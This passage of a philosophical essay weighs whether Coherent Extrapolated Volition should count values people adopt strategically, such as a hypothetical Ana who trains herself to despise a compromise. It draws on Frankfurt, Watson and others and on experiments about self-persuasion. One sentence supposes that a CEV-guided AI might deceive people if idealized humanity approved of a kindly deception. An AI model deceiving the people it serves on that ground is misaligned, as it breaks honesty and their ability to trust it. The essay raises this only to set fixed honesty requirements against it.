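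He also proposed a test of fairness, in which al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same AI, and then follow it themselves. If Ben has hardened too, and teaching first would restore both their original ratings, Ben and Ana could try the test by each choosing one order for both of them. Ben would choose teaching first, because M is better for him than the coin toss. Ana would agree if she judged by her original values, but by her present values M is worth nothing, so she would choose asking first. The test gives a clear answer only if we have already decided whether Ana should use her original or present values.

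Carlsmith's remaining objection, which he calls passivity, is that someone who always defers to an idealized self never gets to decide anything. When the idealized self faces a choice, it can only ask what an idealized self would choose. He thinks we have to create some of our values by choosing them. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith told him he could refuse to follow it. Carlsmith is describing how a person might decide what to make of herself, so his argument does not show that CEV should keep Ana's contempt, even though she chose it and stands by it. Under CEV, designers would decide how much weight her choice gets, and Ben would have to live with the outcome.

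### Growing up in whose company

The clause in CEV about having "grown up farther together" requires more decisions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model how people influence one another, partly to capture the social forces that make them nicer. He also thought the AI might leave out some influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

If the AI models fifty years of friendship between Ana and Ben, she may come to understand why he likes M, and her contempt may soften. If it models fifty more years among the people who taught her to despise compromise, they will keep giving her new reasons to do so. If it has everyone bargain repeatedly, Ben may learn from Ana's success to be stubborn.

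Ana's friends are real people, with as much claim to a place in the extrapolation as Ben. If the designers included only people who would soften Ana, they would have decided against her contempt before the extrapolation began. Yudkowsky says that the AI should take social forces into account if we want it to, but "we" includes Ana and her friends. He also admits that if only 20% of people turned out to be nice, the other 80% might arrange for the nice ones to grow up selfish too.

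*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that all humanity shares a hidden goal that an AI could help us discover. It argues that people instead have their own culture's "thick and particularistic morality". If so, there may be no culturally neutral group in which Ana could grow up. CEV could survive this criticism if people from different cultures would still agree on enough for the AI to act, but that is an empirical question nobody can yet answer.

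### Acting only where procedures agree

A defender of CEV can accept all these differences and tell the AI to act only where reasonable procedures agree. Yudkowsky called unpredictability in what people would come to want "spread". Where spread is high, he wanted the AI to leave options open, and if the uncertainty became too great, to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. He also wanted it to be slower to approve an action than to heed an objection. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Within two days he doubted whether such rules belonged in the starting procedure, because they might make a bad procedure too hard to replace.

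It is unclear how much agreement there would be. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what might happen when people have to restate their moral values in terms of a new understanding of the world. Small differences in how they restate them might leave very similar values far apart, or very different values might converge because they turn out to concern parts of the same thing. Carlsmith expects at least some agreement, since hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks.

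In Ana's case, the two orders both rank X above Y and put Z last, so the AI can rule out Y and Z. They disagree only about whether M beats X, so an AI that waits for agreement can't count her contempt as a reason to choose X or override it to choose M.

Looking for objections doesn't resolve this. Ana objects to M under one procedure, while Ben has a strong complaint about X under both. If only objections that survive every procedure matter, M has the advantage. If an objection from any procedure is enough to block an outcome, the AI can choose neither M nor X. If the AI waits and Z happens in the meantime, Ana and Ben both get nothing. If they have to bargain without the AI, the actual Ana still despises M, so she is as hard to satisfy as before.

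*Position* proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which would bind an AI regardless of people's extrapolated wishes. Under CEV, an AI might deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of a kindly deception, but these requirements would forbid it. They would also presumably stop an AI from softening Ana with comforting lies about M. But asking first and teaching first can both be entirely honest, so the requirements don't determine which to use.

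The AI might instead average the results of the procedures. Let *p* be the share of the weight that goes to procedures that restore Ana's 0.6, with the rest going to procedures that keep her 0. M's average sum is then

0.7 + 0.6*p*

This exceeds X's 1.2 only if *p* is greater than 5/6, so Ana would still get X even if four-fifths of the weight went to procedures that removed her contempt.

M wins much more easily if she has only cooled towards it, from 0.6 to 0.49. Its average sum is then 1.19 + 0.11*p*, so it wins whenever *p* is greater than 1/11. Averaging would defeat the slight shift quite easily but would often reward outright disgust, so people who expected it would have a reason to become more extreme. A majority vote among the procedures would treat the two cases alike, with M winning whenever more than half of them restored the 0.6. But there is no natural way to count procedures,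 and someone could outvote the others by adding ten minor variations on asking first. The designers would still have to decide which procedures to include and how to combine them, and people like Ana would adjust their values to suit those decisions.

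## Whether endorsing a value makes it a person's own

The designers would have less to decide if they knew which of Ana's values were really hers. Her contempt for M occurs in her mind, but so does a tune stuck in her head, and the tune doesn't express anything she thinks or wants. Philosophers call whatever makes a desire a person's own, and not just something that happens in them, identification. On the best-known account, we identify with a desire by wanting to have it and to act on it. CEV contains a rule much like this, and Ana seems well placed to satisfy it.

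### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some first-order desire. He cares most about second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

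Frankfurt then compares three addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the second desire to move him, so he can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than his own. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan cleverly how to get the drug but has no view about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would do what he could to renew it. He couldn't stop if he tried, yet Frankfurt thinks he has made the desire his own by wanting it to move him.

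Ana could resemble any of these people. If her contempt embarrasses her and she wishes it gone, it is no more her own than the unwilling addict's craving is his. If she has never considered whether she wants it, she is a wanton about it. But if she would refuse the pill and wants the AI to count her contempt, she is like the willing addict, and on Frankfurt's account her entrenched value is fully her own.

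On Frankfurt's account, a person's reasons for endorsing a value don't affect whether it is her own. He remarks in a footnote that people may form their second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that nothing essential restricts the basis on which they form them. In another footnote, he imagines that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Both may then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning on the light. Clara could therefore own the contempt her parents taught her if she endorses it.

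Ana wanted to despise M before she did. During her first months among her new friends, she still rated M at 0.6 and wished she didn't. Frankfurt holds that you can't coherently want a desire to be your will unless you already have it, so on his view she had only a wish for a desire she lacked. CEV seems less strict, since it takes account of Fred's hope to become someone who hates nobody, although he is still far from it. A procedure that makes people more as they wish to be might therefore finish Ana's project for her, without her having to spend time with friends she finds tedious. To prevent this, the procedure would have to ignore wishes about oneself that rest only on expected gain, and Frankfurt's account gives no reason to ignore them.

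### One more desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. If Ana feels contempt for M along with some leftover fondness for it, a wish for the contempt to prevail just adds a third desire. She might be a wanton about that wish, having it without caring whether it prevails. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same problem.

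Frankfurt anticipated this objection and replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire and leaves no further question to ask. Watson calls this arbitrary because it seems to mean only that the person refuses to continue to higher orders. He also thinks Frankfurt has ordinary deliberation backwards. In his view, people usually ask what is worth doing, and want a desire to move them because they already judge the action worthwhile.

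Watson distinguishes valuing from wanting instead of appealing to levels. Your values are the principles and ends that you would say, when calm and not deceiving yourself, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath doesn't value the drowning at all. More persistent attitudes that come from upbringing can also fail to be values. Someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it even when they see no justification for staying married.

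Ana trained herself to feel contempt for M, so whether Watson would count that contempt among her values depends largely on what she would say about M in a cool moment. She might say that M is a decent arrangement she has taught herself to loathe. Her contempt would then be like the aversion to divorce, and Watson wouldn't count it among her values even if she wanted the AI to count it. She values a larger share, and the contempt helps her get one. Frankfurt would still call the contempt her own. If she has come to believe, without deceiving herself, that no defensible life could include M, both Watson and Frankfurt would count the contempt as hers.

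Watson mentions in a footnote that people may deliberately cultivate an appetite because of something they value. The appetite can then persist whatever they value later, which he compares to "jumping from an airplane". Ana may have cultivated her disgust for reasons she still accepts or has since abandoned, but the disgust would be much the same either way.

Watson also notes that leaving a desire unsatisfied can hurt, which gives a person a reason to get rid of the desire. Satisfying it is only one way to do that, and he suggests tranquillizers and cold showers as others. So the misery Ana would feel under M gives the AI some reason to choose X, but it is equally a reason to choose M and help her stop minding.

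People who knew that the AI used Watson's test would have an incentive to acquire convictions as well as feelings. Acquiring a conviction is probably harder than acquiring disgust, and riskier, because the AI can correct a false conviction like the one about the ruined towns. Ana would be safer with a conviction that no fact could disprove, such as that compromise is dishonourable.

### Wholeheartedness

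Frankfurt later put more weight on the absence of conflict. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists decisive commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction among the ideas Frankfurt introduced to stop the regress, and doubts how far they succeed. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, discusses Frankfurt's example of someone who checks a sum several times and then decides that no more checking is warranted. Stopping isn't arbitrary, because the person expects further checks to give the same answer. But Holton observes that the example fits less well with a conflict between desires, in which the person embraces one desire and outlaws the other. Ana can stop asking herself about M, but unless M has merits of its own, there is no correct answer for her to have reached.

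In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes people as wholehearted when the desire that moves them conflicts with none of their higher-order desires. He thinks that when you care about something, you want to go on wanting it, and you take steps to refresh the desire if it starts to fade. By contrast, you wouldn't mind if an idle wish to flick away a crumb vanished. This account of caring fits an entrenched value very well. Frankfurt also denies that the value's history matters. He thinks people become responsible for their character by taking responsibility for it, whether or not they produced it.

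Frankfurt now counts an unexamined value as a person's own more readily than he did in 1971, because he treats identification as the default. We make an attitude ours by consenting to it, even "in weary resignation". So although Ana has not thought about her contempt since she adopted it, it is hers until she rejects it.

If Ana rejects her disgust and struggles conscientiously against it, she remains responsible for having brought it about, but not for its continued presence. The disgust also gives her no reason to act. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden desire to kill his beloved son, and says he would have no reason to fire his pistol, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. By the same reasoning, the AI should leave Ana's rejected disgust out of the sum entirely, rather than give it less weight.

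Wholeheartedness is a flawed standard because it favours the most thorough strategists. If Ana still likes parts of M or feels bad about Ben, she is ambivalent, and by this standard she has a weaker claim to own her contempt than if she had trained herself out of every such doubt. Holton notes that Frankfurt came to think people can't end their ambivalence by an act of will, which makes the standard harder to meet. But according to the 2005 lectures, we can sometimes contrive arrangements that make love more likely, and Ana's circle of friends was much like such an arrangement.

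The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks why identification matters. As Holton reports his view, it may matter less for deciding what we are responsible for than for our "psychic health". If so, Ana's wholeheartedness is good for Ana because it spares her a painful inner conflict, but that does not seem to give Ben a reason to accept X.

### The question CEV asks

Under CEV, whether a desire counts depends on whether the person wants it counted. The definition expresses this rule as "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". In a variant of the story about Steve, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that murdering Steve would not help Fred. This Fred resembles the unwilling addict, and the rule gives the right result for both. The rule would also remove Ana's contempt if she were ashamed of it.

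An AI couldn't apply the rule if it looked only at what people choose. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, criticizes the standard concept of preference on this ground, citing Frankfurt's addict. He also describes an experiment in which three-year-olds often pointed at a tray of five treats rather than a tray of two, even though they knew they would get the tray they hadn't pointed at. Their choices suggest a preference for fewer treats, which the children would presumably reject.

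But if the AI ignores contempt that Ana doesn't want counted, a strategic Ana has to acquire both the contempt and the wish that it be counted. If the contempt makes her worse off by 0.1 and the wish by another 0.05, trying for the gain of 0.4 is worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI counts her contempt is above 0.375.

In practice the wish may take her no effort. Once she finds M worthless and X much the best, she wants the AI to choose X, so she has a reason to want it to count whatever would lead to that choice. An adopted value therefore tends to produce the endorsement that protects it. Fred's hatred gives him a similar reason to want his hatred counted, but he also hopes to hate nobody, and on reflection this hope is the stronger one. The rule therefore screens out adopted values only in people who hold an ideal opposed to those values, and a careful strategist would get rid of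 any such ideal before adopting the value.

A still higher-order desire might undo the endorsement. Suppose Ana wants her contempt counted but is ashamed of wanting it. If the AI asks whether she wants that wish included, she says no. Nothing then supports the contempt, and if her old fondness for M is still there underneath, M goes back to 0.6 and the AI chooses it. But she may also regard her shame as squeamishness left over from childhood and want the AI to ignore it. An AI that asks only about the contempt chooses X, one that also asks about the wish chooses M, and one that asks about the shame too chooses X again. Frankfurt thought that common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming ever higher orders of desire, but fatigue wouldn't stop an AI. If Ana approves of herself at every level, her contempt counts wherever the AI stops.

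Holton describes a related difficulty, which arises because endorsements can be as inconsistent as the desires they are supposed to sort out. Someone might decide in favour of desire A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each decision permanently eliminates the rejected desire, the one that survives depends on which pair the person considers first.

Regret looks more promising, because Yudkowsky says we may not want our extrapolated volition to do things in our name that our future selves will predictably regret. Ana may well regret the years she spent on her project. But people often regret what they sacrificed for something they are glad to have, and giving up the contempt wouldn't return the years. She will have little to regret on her own account if the AI chooses X, her favourite outcome by both her old values and her new ones, but she will very much regret it if the AI chooses M.

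Ana might regret what X does to Ben, and that could lead her to disown the contempt. But she would feel the regret only because of her concern for Ben.

Ana might also hear all this and be unmoved. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because we are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He holds that different precautions apply to an AI. So Ana's protest doesn't automatically settle the matter, but a designer needs some reason other than their own wishes to override it.

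### How the value got there

One such ground might be the value's history. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is the person's own, since indoctrination and manipulation can produce those desires too. Hyun therefore requires authentic values to have a causal history free of such influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories externalist if they are based on how people came to be as they are, and internalist if they are based only on people's present psychology.

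John Christman proposed a historical test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). As quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, the test says a person is autonomous relative to a desire only if they did not resist its development when attending to the process, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Christman also requires that the lack of resistance not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that the reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

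Ana designed the process as well as attending to it. She chose the friends and the books, watched her rating of M fall, and was pleased. If she remembers all this accurately, she isn't deceiving herself either. She also knew what reading only one side would do to her and chose it for that reason. Such reading may inhibit reflection, and this might disqualify someone who met those friends and found those books by chance, but it doesn't seem to disqualify her.

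In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele developed his own approach, which considers whether a value arose in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for control over their mental life, including the capacities to assess their values and to sustain or change them as a result. In one of his cases, Chuck enjoyed cruelty when he was young but sometimes felt guilty about it, so he deliberately hardened himself by practising cruelty until the guilt had gone. Sally was kind and gentle until manipulators gave her values like Chuck's overnight. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains that, on this view, Sally differs from Chuck because the process that produced her new attitudes bypassed her capacities for control.

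Chuck's case is like Ana's, except that what he valued was worse. He had a value, judged that he would do better with a purer version of it, and set out to acquire that version by his own efforts. Ana used her capacities for control just as he did. If she had hired a hypnotist, the hypnosis would have bypassed those capacities, although she would still have used them in deciding to hire him. Either way, a value that someone acquires by their own deliberate plan tends to pass both historical tests.

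The tests may even reject the values of people who planned nothing. Clara might well have resisted her upbringing if she had understood that her parents were shaping her to win a larger share. The same goes for the version of Ana whose unconscious mind slowly turned her against M. A man who grew up in a creed that punished doubt may hate heretics only because he was never able to reflect on it, while a man who calmly taught himself to hate them after reading about the parliament faced no such barrier to reflection. Christman's test could exclude the first man's hatred and admit the second's, which is nearly the opposite of what designers would want if they hoped to discourage strategic values.

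Christman later acknowledged some difficulties with his test. It depends on what someone would have done if they had reflected, which accidental factors can affect. People may also feel differently about a trait than about how they developed it, as when someone loves being able to play the piano but hates the way they were taught. Ana might shudder to remember her friends and still be glad of the contempt. A revised test based on whether she now accepts the process could exclude the contempt from her own values, but only if she disliked the scheme itself as well as her friends.

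The results are less surprising given that these theories are meant to protect people from having others' purposes instilled in them, and to say when we may hold people responsible for what they do. Ana is clearly responsible for her contempt. But responsibility for a taste can weaken a person's claim to have others provide for it. Ronald Dworkin, in *What Is Equality?* (1981), imagined a man named Louis who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste in a society that tries to make everyone equally satisfied. Louis really has the taste and is less satisfied without what it requires, yet Dworkin thought that giving him extra resources would be unfair to everyone else. We could likewise say that Ana's contempt is her own but that, because she chose to acquire it, Ben shouldn't have to give anything up to accommodate it.

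### Beginning with a poor reason

One objection to dismissing Ana on these grounds is that many people come to good values through bad reasons. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about how we learn to value something whose worth we can't yet see. In one example, a student in a music appreciation class finds the symphonies dull and keeps herself listening by thinking of a good grade or promising herself chocolate afterwards. But she suspects that these reasons are poor substitutes for a better one, which she will grasp only once she can appreciate the music. Callard thinks it can be rational to act on such provisional reasons, and that the student's efforts should be judged by the standards of the person she is trying to become.

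The student's case differs from the familiar process in which a means becomes an end, because she is trying all along to get something right. Ana wasn't trying to do that when she started. She did not suspect that M was worse than she thought, and she already understood what she stood to gain. Callard would call this ambition, the pursuit of something whose value one already grasps. The student can also discover, after an honest effort, that she doesn't enjoy symphonies, and then stop. Ana's plan would have failed if she had looked closely at M and found that she liked it.

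Even so, Ana could become something like an aspirant along the way. Her friends might introduce her to people whom a compromise had harmed, and she might begin to see a real fault in M that she had missed. Her contempt would then have the same basis as the opinion of the woman who learned what M would do to a place she loves, and the AI should treat it the same way, despite its disreputable origin. Callard's approach seems better here than endorsement or history, because it depends on whether Ana has come to appreciate something about M. But it works only if M has features that merit contempt, and a subjectivist will ask who decides that.

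A person can also aspire to lose a value they took on for advantage. White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who has long apologized when she wasn't wrong, perhaps because she decided to do so to keep the peace. She resolves to stop, but finds herself apologizing again. White distinguishes how Samantha thinks of herself, which has changed, from how the world appears to her, which hasn't. A tense situation still seems to her to call for an apology. If Ana repented, she might likewise keep recoiling from M for years. On Frankfurt's view, she could disown the disgust as long as she fought it. White holds that such a person has not fully left behind who she was or fully become who she wants to be.

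White also warns against confusing aspirants with people in denial, who say "that's not who I really am" and have no interest in changing. Ana might find denial convenient, because she could disown her contempt whenever Ben complained and still be content for the AI to keep counting it.

### Building values from wishes about values

Armstrong, whose early model added up Ana's and Ben's ratings, later proposed a way of constructing a person's values that gives their own endorsements a large role. The method starts with judgments the person makes in ordinary thinking, such as that one outcome is better than another or that an action was a mistake. It adds their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their preferences or about how to combine them. The AI ignores judgments that arise only in unreasonable situations, such as under drugs or after brain surgery. It combines the rest into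 a single utility function, giving more weight to preferences the person holds more intensely. The meta-preferences can change these weights and even the method of combination.

Unlike CEV, this scheme takes a better-informed or more mature version of the person into account only if the actual person wants it to. Reading one-sided books among scornful friends is presumably a reasonable situation, so the scheme includes Ana's disgust.

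Suppose the AI averages her disgust with some remaining fondness that would put M back at 0.6. As with the averaging of procedures, M wins only if the fondness has more than five-sixths of the weight. If Ana disowns the disgust, the AI can give it no weight, and M wins. If she endorses it, she will almost certainly get X. Armstrong was less sure what to do when people disown a preference that is a key part of their identity, and suggested the AI might make it less important without removing it. If disgust had become central to who Ana is, it could therefore keep some influence even after she disowned it.

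Wei Dai objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences (wishes about their own values), and that people with different meta-preferences will end up with different values. He said he would worry less if the AI applied the scheme to someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. If there are moral truths, or better and worse ways of doing philosophy, a procedure that defers to people's current meta-preferences could lock in their mistakes before anyone has learned to correct them. Dai thought competition between AI developers made this more likely, since it would push them to settle on a scheme too early.

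He worries about unexamined meta-preferences, but Ana has thought hard about what she wants the AI to count and why. Requiring people to reflect on their meta-preferences before the AI relies on them would help someone who had picked up a foolish rule from a sermon, but it might only make Ana more confident in hers.

Armstrong replied that where people's meta-preferences are bad, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This could help a person whose harsh principles condemn harmless pleasures. It would not restore the compromise, because Ana's disgust at M is now an ordinary preference and would remain even if the AI ignored all her wishes about that disgust.

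## Evidence on whether tactical stances become sincere values

We have assumed that a person can come to loathe something because loathing it would give her a bargaining advantage, as Ana did with M. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that come closer to Ana's case than Allport's anecdotes do. They give people a reason to argue for a position, then find out what those people privately think of it. Other researchers have started with values that people call absolute and tried to weaken people's commitment to them.

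The results also matter for bluffs. If pretending to despise M tends to make a person despise it a little, an AI that reads the person's mind will find a rating of M below 0.6, even though the person never meant to change it.

### Debaters who don't choose their side

In competitive debates, the organizers announce a motion, for example one regretting that the EU introduced freedom of movement, assign the teams to the two sides at random, and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference of opinion between the two sides must have come from it.

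The debaters estimated how likely it was that a statement useful to one side was true, such as a claim about what British people had told pollsters. They also estimated the chance that teams defending the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they believed. Finally, they split as much as €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a group that campaigns for free movement.

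After the 15 minutes, debaters defending a motion gave the convenient facts a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did, and the gap in confidence was about 6 points. Each gap is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much people's answers vary. The donations hardly differed. On a nine-step scale, the two sides were a tenth of a step apart before the debate, which could easily be chance, and a fifth of a step apart afterwards.

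The donations are the closest of the three measures to what Ana changed, because they depend on what people want to happen as well as what they think is true. Before the debate, the debaters' own politics affected their donations more than the side they had drawn did. Those whose leanings matched the motion favoured it by 0.38 of a step. The comparison is uncertain because the donation question came last in a hurried survey, and because the gap between the sides was larger, at 0.28 of a step, at the two in-person tournaments.

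This supports the hope that extrapolation will remove tactical stances. If arguing against M has mainly given Ana false beliefs about M, an AI can correct them. An AI could also supply arguments for M that she hadn't thought of. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence.

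After an hour of listening to each other, debaters at the online tournaments could name a quarter more arguments for the opposing side than before. Yet across all the tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides was still 5 points. Disagreement along political lines did shrink, from 4.6 points to 1.4 on the factual questions. Schwardmann and colleagues think this is probably because the debate kept reinforcing the positions people had been assigned, and many of them were arguing against their own politics. If so, hearing Ben's case may do little to change Ana's mind while she is still trying to win X.

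There is also some evidence that the gap persists after the incentive has gone. At the two online tournaments, debaters answered the factual questions again on the second day, after arguing about other topics, and about 80% of the post-debate gap remained. However, the follow-up came only a day later and didn't cover donations.

Knowing about the effect seems to offer little protection against it. Tournament judges predicted it fairly well, yet the debaters, who come from the same community, still showed it. The more experienced half of the debaters had a much smaller gap in factual beliefs, but their gap in confidence was no smaller. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. A bluffer who plans to keep her private opinion of M intact may therefore overestimate her ability to do so.

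A bluffer may also do better if she comes to believe her own bluff. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people took an intellectual test and bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident of it, by about 6 percentage points. The experimenters also raised some people's confidence separately, and found that this made them more persuasive. That fits Frank's idea that a sincere attitude works better than a pretence. But people who have talked themselves into overrating their test score will correct their opinion when they see the marked paper, and there is no equivalent check for M.

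### Lawyers, unions and managers

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) tested whether people can argue for someone while keeping their own judgment neutral, as lawyers are taught they can. In ten experiments with 3,104 people, merely offering an incentive to advocate for someone changed what people believed about that person's character and guilt, and about punishment. The bias appeared even in beliefs that are normally very stable, and even when people could earn money for believing the truth. It also appeared among professional lawyers. Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic.

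Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument and found that within 40 minutes their predictions favoured that side. Reminding them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy didn't reduce this bias.

Opinions about guilt and punishment are closer to values than a guess about an opinion poll is. But someone who comes to think a defendant deserves a lighter sentence may only have come to think better of that defendant, without changing their view of what people in general deserve. Ana's change goes deeper if she now finds M worthless however accurately she pictures it.

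The experiments on bargaining are closer to her situation, and their effects are larger. In one that Schwardmann and colleagues review, by Thompson and Loewenstein, 40 people negotiated an imaginary wage. Those playing the union and those playing the manager differed by 0.78 standard deviations on what wage would be fair. In another, by Babcock and colleagues, 94 people read about an imaginary trial and tried to settle it. Some learned which side they would take before reading the case, and others afterwards. Pairs who learned their sides first disagreed more about a fair settlement, by 1.09 standard deviations. Hippel and Hoeppner later repeated this experiment and found a difference of 0.65 standard deviations.

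The Babcock result suggests that much of a role's influence on people's views occurs while they are taking in the evidence. Ana decided to despise M before reading about it, which made her stance more likely to become sincere. Someone who had studied M carefully before hearing how the AI adds up values might be harder to turn against it, even if she tried to do it herself.

These laboratory figures probably overstate the effect, since the average effect among the debaters was only about a fifth as large. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals prefer striking results and that experimenters choose topics that easily divide people.

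### Arguing for higher tuition fees

The classic experiments on this subject seemed to show that people's attitudes change more when they have less to gain. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a boring task and then had them tell others it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 for this rated the task 1.8 points higher than a group who received nothing, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher.

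Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having conflicting thoughts. Someone who praises a dull task for $1 has no good excuse, and can ease the discomfort by deciding that the task was quite interesting. Someone paid $20 has an excuse, so they don't need to change their mind. On this theory, a person who bluffs about M to win a large share of the future has a very good excuse, so she should be among the least likely to come to believe her own bluff.

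Later experimenters usually varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. People who choose to argue against their own opinion have less of an excuse than people who follow an instruction, so they should change their opinion more. In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, they did so by 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten people.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a modified version of the paradigm with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and wanted arguments in favour. An experimenter reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told a second group to begin writing. A third group, also free to refuse,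 wrote about other policies the university might consider. All three groups then rated their agreement with the fee rise from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9. In most laboratories, participants had already rated it at least a week earlier.

Being free to refuse made students feel freer but made no detectable difference to their opinions. Support for the fee rise went up by 1.00 point on average among students who could refuse and by 0.97 among those who had simply followed instructions. Writing the arguments did affect opinions, as support rose by only 0.47 in the group that wrote about other policies, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. The students who had argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them, with an average rating of about 2.6.

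Dissonance may not explain why the students' attitudes changed. Students who argued for the fee rise felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies. But among those free to refuse, the students who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the rise. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because supporting the rise would have relieved the conflict. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons for the rise.

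Critics replied that the students who followed instructions had also felt fairly free, rating their freedom at 4.4 out of 9 on average, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings for such groups and still claimed to find the classic effect. A reanalysis by other critics found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer changed their minds more. But students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free to argue for them and also been less likely to change their minds. Sleegers and colleagues don't think they have refuted dissonance theory, but they show that the earlier evidence was limited, since few of the studies they list had more than about 30 people in each group.

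So we can't count on a big reward to keep a bluffer's private opinion from changing. If people change their minds by thinking of reasons, Ana's years of reading and talking matter more than her motive for starting, and a bluffer who has to keep defending her bluff in public will think of many reasons too.

The students' shift was small, but Ana needs only a small one. Writing the arguments moved the students about half a point further than writing about something else did, or roughly 7% of the scale's length. If Ana's rating of M fell by the same fraction of her scale, it would go from 0.6 to about 0.53, and M would still win with 1.23 against X's 1.2. A second fall of that size would make X win. The comparison is crude, because a questionnaire isn't Armstrong's scale and no one had the students write a second essay to see whether the effect would add up. But the students wrote for at most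 five minutes and weren't trying to change their own minds. These results don't show that people can teach themselves disgust, but people do seem able to make themselves like something slightly less.

### A nuclear programme that some Iranians call sacred

Part of the public can also come to see an issue as beyond compromise. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, recruited 1,997 Iranians online, some living in Iran and some abroad. They asked 1,418 of them about nuclear energy and the other 579 about nuclear weapons. They counted the programme as a sacred value for anyone who said Iran shouldn't give it up however great the benefits. By this measure, it was sacred to 14% of those asked about nuclear energy and 13% of those asked about nuclear weapons.

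The participants then considered an imaginary deal in which Iran and Israel would both surrender their nuclear facilities. In one version the United Nations would also give Iran $40 billion, and in another it would impose further sanctions if Iran refused. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding the money or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The evidence is fairly weak for the drop in approval and stronger for the rise in expected anger. Neither effect appeared among people who didn't hold nuclear energy sacred, or in the answers about weapons.

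People who react like this are unlike Cederborg's Steve, who would compromise on his hatred if offered enough in return. Someone who finds such an offer insulting may be much harder to satisfy, and a strategist who understood this would have a reason to want a value that makes such offers insulting.

The dispute is recent compared with the religious and territorial conflicts usually studied in research on sacred values. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), a smaller study, had already found that some Iranians treated the nuclear programme as sacred. Iran's leaders had called it an inalienable right that they would never give up. In the 2010 survey, participants who held the programme sacred were more religious and nationalistic than the others, and more likely to favour the flag of the Islamic Republic. They made up 18% of participants in the more rural provinces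 and 13% in urban areas such as Tehran. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that people who held it sacred may have heard more of the government's sacred language and less from Western media.

That may be how it happened, but a one-time survey can't show it. Religious supporters of the government might have felt this way about any project that foreign powers opposed, whatever their leaders said. The survey also can't show whether the leaders spoke as they did for bargaining advantage or because they meant it. Even if their stance began as a tactic, citizens who adopted it could be entirely sincere, like Clara, whose parents taught her to despise compromise. The percentages don't describe Iranians in general, since 83% of the participants were men and more than three-quarters had degrees.

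### Asking people for exceptions

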